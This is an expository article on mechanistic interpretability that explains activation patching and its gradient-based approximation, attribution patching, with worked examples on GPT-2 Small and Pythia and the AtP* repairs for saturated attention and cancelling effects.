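# Localising behaviour to transformer components with linear approximations

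## Components, interventions and derivatives

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its parts. Much of it concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. One of its basic tasks is localisation, which means finding the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The direct way to test a part is to change it and run the model again. A large model has far too many parts to test this way, so researchers often estimate the effect of a change from derivatives, which measure how fast an output changes when an internal quantity changes slightly. Derivatives take little compute, but they describe the model accurately only near the point where they are computed, and the changes researchers want to predict are often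 not small.

### The residual stream and its components

A transformer language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and each layer adds to it.

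Two kinds of parts do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, multiplies the sum by learned matrices and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, which gives the activations of its neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The logits are then a linear function of a sum, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out term by term. Leaving aside a final normalisation step:

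logits = (x + Σ head outputs + Σ MLP outputs) · W_U

Here x is the embedding of the last token, the sums run over all layers at the last position, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which maps the stream to the vocabulary.

Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones, because every head and MLP takes its input from the stream. Changing an early head's output therefore has a direct effect through the head's own term, which one can compute from the formula, and an indirect effect through everything downstream. The indirect effect passes through nonlinear steps: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the MLP's activation function, and the layer normalisation that rescales the stream before each block. Because of these steps, the first derivative does not predict the effect of a change to a component exactly, as it would if everything after the component were linear.

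Researchers choose what counts as a component. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, or intermediate variables between input and output. Others have used whole layer outputs, the separate query, key and value vectors inside a head, learned features (directions in activation space that an auxiliary network picks out) and directions in the weight matrices. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) criticises papers for often leaving these units undefined. The choice affects how many components there are to test as well as what the results mean. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so one neuron on a twenty-token prompt gives twenty nodes to test. They also cite mounting evidence that individual neurons are the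 wrong unit, and that meaningful units correspond to directions across many neurons.

### The indirect-object task

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A prompt names two people and then repeats one of them as the subject of a second clause: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. To turn the behaviour into a number one takes the logit difference:

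M = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive M means that the model rates the right name as more likely than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 such prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56 and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, though its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter score that requires the right name to beat the whole vocabulary, not just one other name.

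Wang and colleagues then proposed a circuit for the task, meaning a subgraph of the model's components and connections that carries out the behaviour. It contains 26 heads, and its main path has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, at the end of the prompt, use that signal to steer attention away from "John". A third group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. To measure faithfulness, or how well the circuit alone reproduces the whole model, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. The logit difference kept 87% of its full value.

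### Activation patching

The usual way to test a component needs two prompts. Take the sentence above as the first, and as the second the same sentence with one name changed: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the right answer is now "John". Run the model on the second prompt and store its activations. Run it on the first and record M. Then run it on the first prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the stored value and let the model recompute everything after it. This is activation patching. The run in which the overwriting happens is the base run, and the run that supplies the replacement is the source run. If a is the component's activation in the base run and δ is the source activation minus a (the patch direction), the isolated effect of the component is

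M(a + δ) − M(a)

Suppose that M is 3.5 in the base run and −3.5 in the source run, and that patching one head lowers M in the base run to 2.1. The isolated effect is −1.4. Dividing by the full gap of −7 gives 0.2, so patching this head alone moves the output a fifth of the way from one answer to the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023) normalise the logit difference in this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. A score can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the output the wrong way (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

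The components that the procedure finds depend on how the two prompts differ. Both prompts are in English, describe a trip to a store and call for a name. A component that responds only to those shared facts has nearly the same activation in both runs, so δ is close to zero and the patch has almost no effect, even if the component is essential to the task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists alternative prompt pairs for this task. Changing which person gives, while leaving the names in their places, traces both the value and the position of the indirect object. Also swapping the order of the two names, so that the indirect object keeps its position, traces only its value. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones traces every relevant component, including those that detect whether a name is repeated at all.

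Some researchers skip the second prompt and add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar tokens on factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, and found that the peak effect of patching MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise breaks the model's ordinary mechanisms by feeding them inputs unlike any seen in training, and they recommend token swaps. Even with a sensible pair of prompts, patching single heads on the indirect-object task identified only one of the three name movers. Papers score their derivative estimates against the isolated effect, which is well defined, but a list of components with large isolated effects is not enough to identify a circuit.

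The choice of metric also matters, especially when taking derivatives. The logit difference is mostly linear in the residual stream, and it cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. Probability is exponential in the logits, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is worse because it stays constant, with a derivative of zero, until the top answer changes. But the logit difference can mislead when the base run strongly favours the wrong name. Any patch that simply damages the model then pushes the two names' logits closer together, and M rises as if the patch had restored something.

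### Noising and denoising

Papers usually call the prompt that shows the behaviour "clean" and the contrasting prompt "corrupted". Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, which tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, which tests whether a component is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. Suppose, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, that a later component C responds only when both A and B carry the right signal. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing because B still has its corrupted value. If either signal is enough for C, denoising A or B alone restores the behaviour, and noising only one of them has no effect.

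The two labels are nearly arbitrary for the John-and-Mary pair, since both prompts pose the same task with different answers. They are not arbitrary when the source prompt uses three unrelated names, because that prompt has no right answer to restore.

Papers differ in which run they call "clean", which makes them confusing to compare. Kramár and colleagues patch by noising, so their base run is the clean one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the clean activation is the replacement. "Base" and "source" avoid this confusion because they name a run's role in the experiment, regardless of which prompt it uses.

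### The cost of testing everything

Patching needs a separate forward pass for each component and each pair of prompts. This is quick for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but impractical for the neurons of a large model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a hundred forward passes a second, which is generous for a model of that size, patching every node would take more than ten months for one pair of prompts. Averaging over a few hundred pairs would take a few hundred times as long. Better hardware has not removed the problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and text, gives the same reason for not patching exhaustively.

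### From the patch to its derivatives

Hold the prompt, the weights and every other part of the computation fixed, except for what the patch itself changes downstream. The metric M is then a function of one vector, the activation a, and calculus offers a standard approximation to it near any point, the Taylor expansion:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The gradient ∇M is the vector of first derivatives of M with respect to the coordinates of a. Its i-th entry, ∂M/∂aᵢ, is the rate at which M changes as aᵢ changes and the other coordinates stay fixed. The product ∇M · δ is the change M would undergo if it kept changing at its initial rate all the way along the patch direction. This is the tangent estimate, and using it in place of the isolated effect is called attribution patching. The method is attractive because one backward pass (the procedure that also computes gradients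 in training) gives ∇M for all components at once.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, with entries ∂²M/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ, and describes how the gradient changes as a moves. Half of δᵀHδ is the leading correction to the tangent estimate, and δᵀHδ divided by the squared length of δ is the curvature of M in the patch direction. The remainder contains all terms of third order and above. If M is smooth enough, it shrinks with the cube of the length of δ.

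When the output y is a vector, such as the residual stream several layers later, its first derivatives with respect to the input a form a matrix called the Jacobian, J, with entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂aⱼ. To first order, changing the input by δ changes y by Jδ. The gradient is the special case where y is a single number.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the length of δ as well as on the model. Take M(a) = eᵃ at a = 0, where every derivative equals 1. For δ = 0.1, the true change is 0.1052, the first-order estimate is 0.1 and the second-order estimate is 0.105. For δ = 2, the true change is 6.39, the first-order estimate is 2 and the second-order estimate is 4. Taylor's theorem guarantees accuracy for sufficiently small steps, but in activation patching δ is fixed as the full difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts. Whether δ is small enough therefore has to be measured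 for each model and component.

### Activations and parameters

The same algebra applies to a different object. The parameters θ of a model are its learned weights, the entries of all those matrices, and one can differentiate with respect to them instead. Usually the function is then the loss L(θ), the average prediction error over a dataset:

L(θ + ε) = L(θ) + ∇L · ε + ½ εᵀHε + remainder

An activation exists only during a run, so its derivative is specific to one prompt and the current weights, and predicts the effect of overwriting the activation in that run. A weight is present in every run and acts at every token position. Its derivative depends on the current weights and a dataset, and predicts the effect of editing the model. For example, an attention head has a separate output at each position of each prompt but only one set of matrices. Replacing its output at the last position of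 the John-and-Mary sentence does not change how the head processes other texts, but changing its matrices does. Training drives the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights towards zero, so for a well-trained model the second-order term often provides most of the information about a weight edit's effect. For activations, the first-order term is usually the place to start.

To interpret a number from such a calculation, a reader therefore needs to know which intervention it predicts and whether anyone carried that intervention out. The product ∇M · δ predicts the change in M when one component alone takes its source value in one base run. It does not predict the effect of setting the component to zero, which is a step in another direction, or of the reverse patch, which starts from another point with another gradient. Nor does it cover patching several components together,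 because their effects can interact. If a researcher ranks heads by ∇M · δ, patching them one at a time tests the predictions behind the ranking. Deleting the top twenty heads at once is a different test, which the ranking can pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with the accuracy of the derivatives.

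## Attribution patching on a name-completion task in GPT-2 Small

Researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of changes inside a network well before anyone applied them to transformers. Engineers who wanted smaller image-recognition networks could remove each unit in turn and measure the loss again, which was accurate but too slow. Molchanov and colleagues, in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), instead estimated the result with a first-order Taylor expansion. Removing a unit changes its activation from h to 0, so the predicted change in the loss C is −h · ∂C/∂h. Their method prunes the units with the smallest predicted change. Figurnov and colleagues had already used a first-order score in *PerforatedCNNs* (2015), a method that speeds up image networks by skipping the computation at some positions.

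Neel Nanda applied the same algebra to activation patching in *Attribution Patching* (2023), a write-up of an unfinished project from his time at Anthropic. Where pruning would set a component to zero, his version replaces its value with the one from a second prompt and predicts the effect on a logit difference. He tested it on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, swapping the roles of the two John-and-Mary prompts so that Mary gives the bag in the base run and John gives it in the source run. M is still Mary's logit minus John's, so it starts out negative, and a patch with a positive effect pushes the model towards "Mary".

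### Scoring every component in three passes

Each coordinate of a component's activation contributes its own change times the slope of M, and the sum is the tangent estimate:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂M/∂aᵢ = ∇M · δ

Suppose an attention head's output has only two coordinates, (0.2, 1.0) in the base run and (0.5, 0.4) in the source run, and the gradient of M in the base run is (2, −1). Then δ is (0.3, −0.6), and the estimate is 0.3 × 2 + (−0.6) × (−1) = 1.2.

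A forward pass on the source prompt gives the source activation, a forward pass on the base prompt gives the base activation, and a backward pass from M through the base run gives the gradient. The same three passes cover every component, not just this head. The forward passes compute all the activations anyway, so they only need to be stored. The backward pass applies the chain rule from M towards the input, so it computes the derivatives with respect to later activations on its way to earlier ones. Training needs these derivatives only to compute the weight gradients, but attribution patching uses them directly. Once the activations and derivatives are in memory, each score takes some multiplications and a sum.

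Activation patching cannot share computation this way because each patch changes the downstream activations differently, whereas the gradient estimates all start from the same unpatched run.

Nanda calculated how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1,200 heads (48 layers of 25). On a 100-token prompt each head has 100 outputs, so patching every output separately takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, roughly 30,000 times fewer.

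He conceded that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because one could patch each head at all positions together and then split up by position only the heads that turn out to matter. That first sweep would take 1,200 passes, which shrinks the advantage to a factor of 300. The advantage grows again for neurons, because GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of them. That means about 31 million patches on this prompt, while attribution patching still takes four passes.

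### Which scores add up

Since the estimate is a sum over coordinates, one can split it or merge it at will. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. An attention layer adds its heads' outputs together before they enter the residual stream, so the layer's patch direction is the sum of the heads' patch directions, and they all share one gradient:

∇M · (δ₁ + δ₂ + …) = ∇M · δ₁ + ∇M · δ₂ + …

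An attention layer's score is therefore exactly the sum of its heads' scores, and an MLP layer's score is likewise the sum of its neurons' scores.

Scores from different layers can't simply be added, because earlier heads feed later ones. Consider a toy model in which head A outputs a, a later head B outputs 2a, and M is the sum of the two outputs. The value of a is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Patching A alone raises M by 3, with 1 coming directly from A and 2 through B. Patching B alone raises M by 2. The scores add up to 5, but M differs between the runs by only 3, because the total counts A's influence through B twice. The toy model is linear, so both scores are exact and a better approximation would not help.

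Even within a layer, the real effects of patching heads need not add up the way the estimates do. When a later component needs signals from two heads in the layer at once, the estimate for the pair is still the sum of the two separate estimates, so it leaves out the interaction.

### Agreement with the exact patches

Nanda plotted attribution patching estimates against activation patching results on GPT-2 Small. The two agreed well for head outputs and for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside the heads. It made little difference whether he treated a head as one unit across the prompt or scored it separately at each position. The estimates were also good for the outputs of whole attention layers and most MLP layers, but bad for the whole residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer. Using the high-scoring heads, he recovered the broad outline of the circuit that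 Wang and colleagues had found.

He judged "well" and "bad" by looking at scatter plots. Zhang and Wang later measured how accurate the estimates were for heads, using the same model and task over 100 prompts, but with the log-probability of the right name as the metric. For the five heads with the largest isolated effects, the average error of the estimate was 18% of the range of the true effects. The 20 heads with the highest estimates included 95% of the 20 with the largest isolated effects. On this task, the estimates are therefore accurate enough to shortlist heads, but rather imprecise as measurements of any one head.

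Some of the disagreement came from backup heads, which take over in GPT-2 Small when a name mover head stops working. According to Nanda, their nonlinear reactions cancel out over the full patch but not at its start. The slope at the start is then steep, so a head's estimated importance is high even if the rest of the model fully compensates for the patch. He was inclined to see this as an advantage, since researchers would like to know about redundant heads.

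### LayerNorm and the size of the patch

Nanda used LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each block, to explain why heads did well and the residual stream did badly. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so its outputs all have the same length, up to a learned rescaling. Lengthening or shortening the input doesn't change the output. If v is the input with its mean removed, the derivative of the normalisation deletes the part of a small change that points along v and multiplies the part at right angles to v by a constant.

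A two-dimensional example shows what this does to a large patch. Let v be (1, 0) in the base run and (0, 1) in the source run, let the normalisation rescale vectors to length 1, and let M be the second coordinate minus the first. Patching takes M from −1 to 1, a change of 2. The patch direction is (−1, 1), and the derivative removes its first coordinate because that coordinate lies along v. The estimate is therefore 1, half the true effect, because it leaves out the effect of removing the old content. For a small patch at right angles to v, such as (0, 0.1), the true change is 0.104 and the estimate is 0.1.

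A single head usually contributes a small part of the residual stream, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions its output is nearly orthogonal to the rest, so LayerNorm should hardly affect the estimate. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and much of it can lie along v. Nanda expected the estimates for the stream to be nearly perfect close to the last layer, where little computation remains. They were not, and he attributed this to LayerNorm.

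Relative size also contributes to the first MLP layer's poor result, since the stream is still small when that layer adds to it. He gave another reason too, which is that in GPT-2 Small this layer seems to work as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is no particular reason for the model to behave smoothly between "John" and "Mary".

He also suggested a possible fix: treating LayerNorm's divisor as a constant when taking the gradient. This gives the right answer of 2 in the two-dimensional case. He thought this was principled as long as the model does not use LayerNorm to compute anything.

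### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If LayerNorm causes most of the error on the residual stream, a model without LayerNorm should show much less of it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation, which varies from token to token, with a fixed average, which makes the normalisation step linear. Replacing it everywhere at once breaks the model, so they converted one normalisation step at a time and trained the model a little further in between. The resulting GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.10 for the original. Because further training alone could change the results, they also trained a control copy with LayerNorm for the same number of steps, and its loss was 3.01.

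They then took 480 prompts from the indirect-object task and patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching was known to do badly. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors of the estimates over all token positions in the control model and subtracted the same sum for the model without LayerNorm. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. They found no improvement. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, in units of normalised logit difference, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

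The LayerNorm removal itself had worked. Direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's direct effect on the logits by treating LayerNorm as linear, had an average error of 49% for the heads of the original model and 0% after LayerNorm was removed.

LayerNorm is probably not the main reason the estimates fail on GPT-2 Small's residual stream, and Baroni and colleagues suspect the transformer's other nonlinearities. The size of the patch may still be part of the explanation, because replacing the whole stream can push the attention softmax and the MLP activation functions far from the point where the gradient was valid, with or without LayerNorm.

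The experiment does not entirely rule out Nanda's account. A model that has learned to work without LayerNorm may rely more on its other nonlinear parts, and the control copy cannot rule this out. All the tested sites also had at least one full block between them and the output. After the last block, only LayerNorm and a linear map remain before the logit difference, so any error there must come from LayerNorm, and removing LayerNorm makes the estimate exact by construction.

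### A source of hypotheses

Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which more rigorous methods then have to confirm. In its simplest use, a researcher runs activation patching on the highest-scoring components. A false positive wastes one forward pass, but a false negative is worse because the researcher never tests that component.

Researchers still use the method to draw up such lists. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that drive learned features for spatial relations such as "on top of" in models that take both images and text. Their metric was the strength of the feature, and their contrasting run replaced the image's embeddings with an average. They computed the estimates in both directions, starting once from the run with the image and once from the run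 without it, and largely the same heads ranked highest. They also showed that a top head attends to the relevant part of the picture while low-ranked heads do not. These checks make the ranking more believable, but the second estimate also relies on a gradient, and observing where a head attends does not intervene on it. The heads' causal role therefore remains a hypothesis in Nanda's sense.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) identify a weakness in patching only the top of the list. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The estimates for these components tended to be wrong on new prompts too, so averaging over more prompts does not remove the error. On larger models, they patched some MLP neurons exactly and used the median error of those neurons to correct the estimates for the rest. When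 they patched the highest-scoring neurons, this correction increased the overall error in eight of nine settings.

It helped to base the correction on a small sample of neurons from across the whole range of scores and use the remaining patches on the top of the list. For Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time on top-scoring neurons alone. This is a good reason to patch a few low-scoring components too, because the errors at the top of a list are a poor guide to the errors further down.

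### Where both methods fail, and where only one does

Nanda also argued that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails too, namely on features that matter only in combination. A name mover depends on its query for information about which name is repeated, and on its keys for information about where the names are. If the two prompts differ in both respects, patching either input alone has little effect, whether one runs the patch or estimates it. On this view, the remedy is to choose a better pair of prompts, such as one that keeps the names in place, so that only the query has to change and both methods can detect it.

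The argument is sound for interactions, but Nanda's own write-up describes another way for a gradient to fail. An attention weight very close to zero or one has a slope near zero, as does a neuron deep in the flat part of its activation function. A full patch can move either one out of its flat region and change the output a lot. Activation patching measures that change, but the gradient predicts almost none of it. He expected problems in circuits that depend on a few such attention weights, in circuits that rely heavily on MLPs, and in the early layers of long chains of computation.

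Later evidence has mostly gone against the claim. Kramár and colleagues, including Nanda, found two classes of significant false negatives, in which attribution patching misses components that activation patching finds. One class comes from saturated attention and the other from effects that cancel. They also found that attribution patching beat every other fast approximation they tried, which partly supports using it for a first pass.

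Attribution patching produced a false negative even on the name task, Nanda's own test case. In Zhang and Wang's rankings of GPT-2's heads, head 11 of layer 4, a member of the known circuit, is 7th by isolated effect but 27th by attribution patching, which gives an estimate 4.4 times too small. Someone who checked only that method's top 20 would have missed it. Zhang and Wang trace most of the method's error to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component.

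*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports the worst disagreement. The exact and estimated effects in π0.5, a robot-control model, had no significant correlation (r = 0.089, p = 0.49). For changes to direction words in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but activation patching gave a negative effect. The plotted effects are for whole layers, so the patches may be the large kind that Nanda warned about.

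## Missed components in Pythia-12B and the AtP* repairs

Nanda tested his estimates on one task in one small model and judged the fit by eye. He later wrote, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, that his original write-up had not tested the approximation well. He pointed readers to a more systematic test by Kramár and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included him. They compared attribution patching (AtP) with exact patching and several other shortcuts on four open language models from the Pythia family. The four models range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The team found two reasons why AtP misses important components, and their modified version, AtP*, includes a repair for each.

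### The cost of a missed component

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter. They rank all components by the size of their scores, then patch them one at a time from the top, a step they call verification. Verification rules out false positives with little compute, but false negatives are far down the list, so finding one requires first patching every component above it.

The team therefore measures a method by its cost of verified recall, the number of forward passes it takes to find the K components with the largest isolated effects, counting both estimation and verification. Suppose a method ranks the three most important components 1st, 2nd and 4,000th. Finding the top two takes two patches on top of the estimation, but finding the top three takes 4,000. Forty unimportant components near the top of the list would add only forty passes. To summarize a method in one number,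 the team averages the number of passes over K on a logarithmic scale, with weight 1/K so that each order of magnitude counts about equally, and divides by the result for a perfect ordering.

The same asymmetry explains how AtP* averages over many prompt pairs. A patch can raise M on some pairs and lower it on others. If the true effects on two pairs are +1.0 and −0.8, the average effect is 0.1, and small errors in the two estimates could easily turn that into zero. The paper defines a component's importance as the size of its average effect, but its estimate averages the absolute values, which gives 0.9 here. This overstates the component's importance, but verification corrects the error with little compute.

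### Saturated attention

Many of the worst misses were queries and keys. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with a key, after rescaling, is that key's score, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. With only two keys, the weight on the first one is

w = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

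The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A head with more keys follows the same curve if only one key changes, because the combined contribution of the other keys to the softmax then stays fixed.

Let s be the first key's lead over the second. Suppose that s is 8 in the base run and that patching the key takes it to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of about −0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient estimate for a step of −10 is about −0.003, more than 250 times too small. The error depends heavily on the starting point:

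| s in the base run | s after the patch | True change in weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.003 |
| −2 | 8 | +0.88 | +1.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.10 |

The second row is the first patch in reverse. It starts on a steeper part of the curve, and the estimate is only about a fifth too large. False negatives arise when the base run is in a flat region and the patch moves it out of that region.

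Attention weights near zero cause the same trouble. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001 that is 6.9, so the gradient at the starting point is almost useless for predicting the effect of a patch that large. The same paper found that freezing the attention weights left 0.90 of the effect of patching whole activations, which suggests that such patches often act by other routes. Queries and keys, however, affect the model only through the attention weights.

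Kramár and colleagues found signs of saturation in Pythia-12B. On a prompt about cities and countries, they ranked queries, keys, values and head outputs by isolated effect and by AtP score. Many of the components that AtP ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed an attention weight.

### Recomputing the softmax

The QK fix, the repair for queries and keys, lies between exact patching and AtP because it recomputes the softmax exactly and linearises only what comes after.

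For a query, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the queries. Run it on the base prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
2. Combine the source query with the base keys and apply the softmax. The result is the set of weights that the head would have if only this query changed.
3. Subtract the base weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient of M with respect to the attention weights.

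As a formula:

estimate = (w_patched − w_base) · ∂M/∂w

If a query patch moves the score difference in the two-key head from 8 to −2, the attention weights change by −0.88 and +0.88. If the gradient of M is 2 for the first weight and −1 for the second, the repaired estimate is −0.88 × 2 + 0.88 × (−1) = −2.64, while plain AtP gives −0.01.

Keys take more work because the head can attend to the same key from every later position. Patching one key changes the attention weights at all those positions, so the estimate has to add up the effects. Recomputing every softmax for every key would take work that grows with the cube of the prompt length.

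AtP* avoids this by using the fact that when only one key's score changes, the weights on the other keys stay in the same proportions. A change of Δs in the score multiplies the odds w/(1 − w) of the patched key by e^(Δs), which gives its new weight, and the other keys share the remainder as before. For example, let the weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let the patch raise the first score by 1.39. The odds on the first key go from 1 to 4, so its weight becomes 0.8. The others shrink to 0.12 and 0.08, still in the ratio 3 to 2. The compute needed now grows with the square of the prompt length, as it does for ordinary attention. Repairing the scores of all the queries and keys in the model takes less compute than two forward passes.

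The QK fix removes the error from one nonlinear step but leaves every later step linearised. Zhang and Wang trace most of AtP's error to the network downstream of the component, so they regard AtP* as incomplete. This criticism describes the method fairly, but their evidence against local corrections comes from the activation functions of MLP neurons. They also left AtP* out of their main accuracy comparison because it scores components at a different granularity. It is therefore still unclear how much error the QK fix leaves in the scores of queries and keys.

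### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

AtP can also miss a component when nothing is saturated. Suppose that patching a neuron raises M by 1.00 through its direct path to the output and lowers M by 0.90 through its influence on later layers, so the isolated effect is 0.10. The gradient is usually accurate for the direct path, which contains little besides the final normalisation and a linear map, but less so for the indirect path, which runs through softmaxes and activation functions. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 instead of −0.90, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. If it understated the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate would be 0.19, and this error would not make a filter miss the neuron.

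The repair for this, GradDrop, computes the estimate once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its base value, so any indirect effect that passes through the layer drops out of the estimate. GradDrop then averages the absolute values:

score = 1/(L − 1) · Σ_ℓ |∇M^(ℓ) · δ|

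Here L is the number of layers and ∇M^(ℓ) is the gradient with layer ℓ removed. The divisor is L − 1 because removing the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the neuron above is in the first layer of a five-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through the third. Removing layer 3 leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Removing layer 2, 4 or 5 leaves 0.01 each time, and removing layer 1 gives 0. The score is 1.03 divided by 4, or 0.26. In a model with 36 layers, like Pythia-12B, the same neuron would score (1.00 + 34 × 0.01)/35, or about 0.04. Neither score is a good estimate of an effect of 0.10, but both are well above 0.01, so the neuron moves up the list, which is enough for filtering.

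GradDrop rarely pushes a component far down the list, because most effects do not depend on most layers. If only four of the 36 layers matter for a component's indirect effect, its score with GradDrop is at least 31/35 (89%) of its score without it. A large increase in the score requires a lot of cancellation between paths, which the team considers possible but unlikely for most components.

To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. In the worked example this ratio is 10. Of the three most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected among Pythia-12B's neurons on the city prompt, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. At a ratio of 12.2, if the direct and total effects have the same sign, overstating the indirect effect by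 9% brings the estimate to zero.

The third neuron had a ratio of 0, meaning it had no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled. Two indirect paths through different layers could have offset each other, and GradDrop would disrupt that too, but the ratio provides no evidence for it. Three neurons on one prompt pair show that cancellation occurs in a real model, but the sample is too small to show how common it is.

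### The test on Pythia

Since the true ranking requires patching every component exactly, the team kept the prompts short and few. They used three single pairs and two larger sets:

| Prompts | Base run | Source run | Components in the cost comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| City pair | Barcelona, with the country to fill in | Beijing, with the country to fill in | Neurons |
| Indirect-object pair | Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives the drink | The same, but Ashley gives the drink | Attention |
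| Random pair | A fragment about a festival | A fragment about rules and regulations | Both |
| Indirect-object set | 120 pairs built from six names | A third name replaces the giver | Attention |
| "A" or "an" set | 100 pairs, with objects that take "a" | Objects that take "an" | Neurons |

At every token position, each head contributes four components (a query, a key, a value and an output) and each MLP neuron contributes one. The team took each neuron's activation after the nonlinear function. An exact patch has the same effect on either side of the function, but a gradient taken after it has one fewer nonlinear step to approximate. Later measurements by Zhang and Wang support this choice. A second-order correction reduced AtP's error by 56% to 67% for activations taken before the function, but by only 2% to 7% for those taken after it. They attribute the smaller reduction to the near-linearity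 of the remaining computation.

M was the negative log-probability of the right answer in the base run. This makes the test somewhat harder for AtP than the logit difference would, because log-probability is not linear in the logits.

The competing methods all patch exactly. The simplest patches components one by one in random order. Two others patch whole blocks of components and then search inside the blocks with the largest effects. A fourth, subsampling, patches random subsets and works out each component's contribution from the averages. The team tuned the settings of these methods to perform best on the same measure that it used for the comparison. AtP has no settings to tune, so the comparison if anything favours its competitors.

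### Where each repair pays

AtP beat all the competing methods, and the repairs improved it further. On the city prompt pair, the QK fix accounted for most of the improvement for attention components, while GradDrop improved the ranking of some badly ranked neurons. AtP* still missed some components, but the curves for the compute needed to find 90% of the most important components, instead of all of them, showed that the misses were a small minority.

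The city and indirect-object pairs are favourable cases because the two prompts differ in one controlled respect, so the patch disturbs a fairly specific mechanism. The random pair consists of two unrelated fragments of text, and AtP and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on it. The team takes this as tentative evidence that the method does not depend on a well-defined circuit or a carefully matched source prompt, though a single random pair cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

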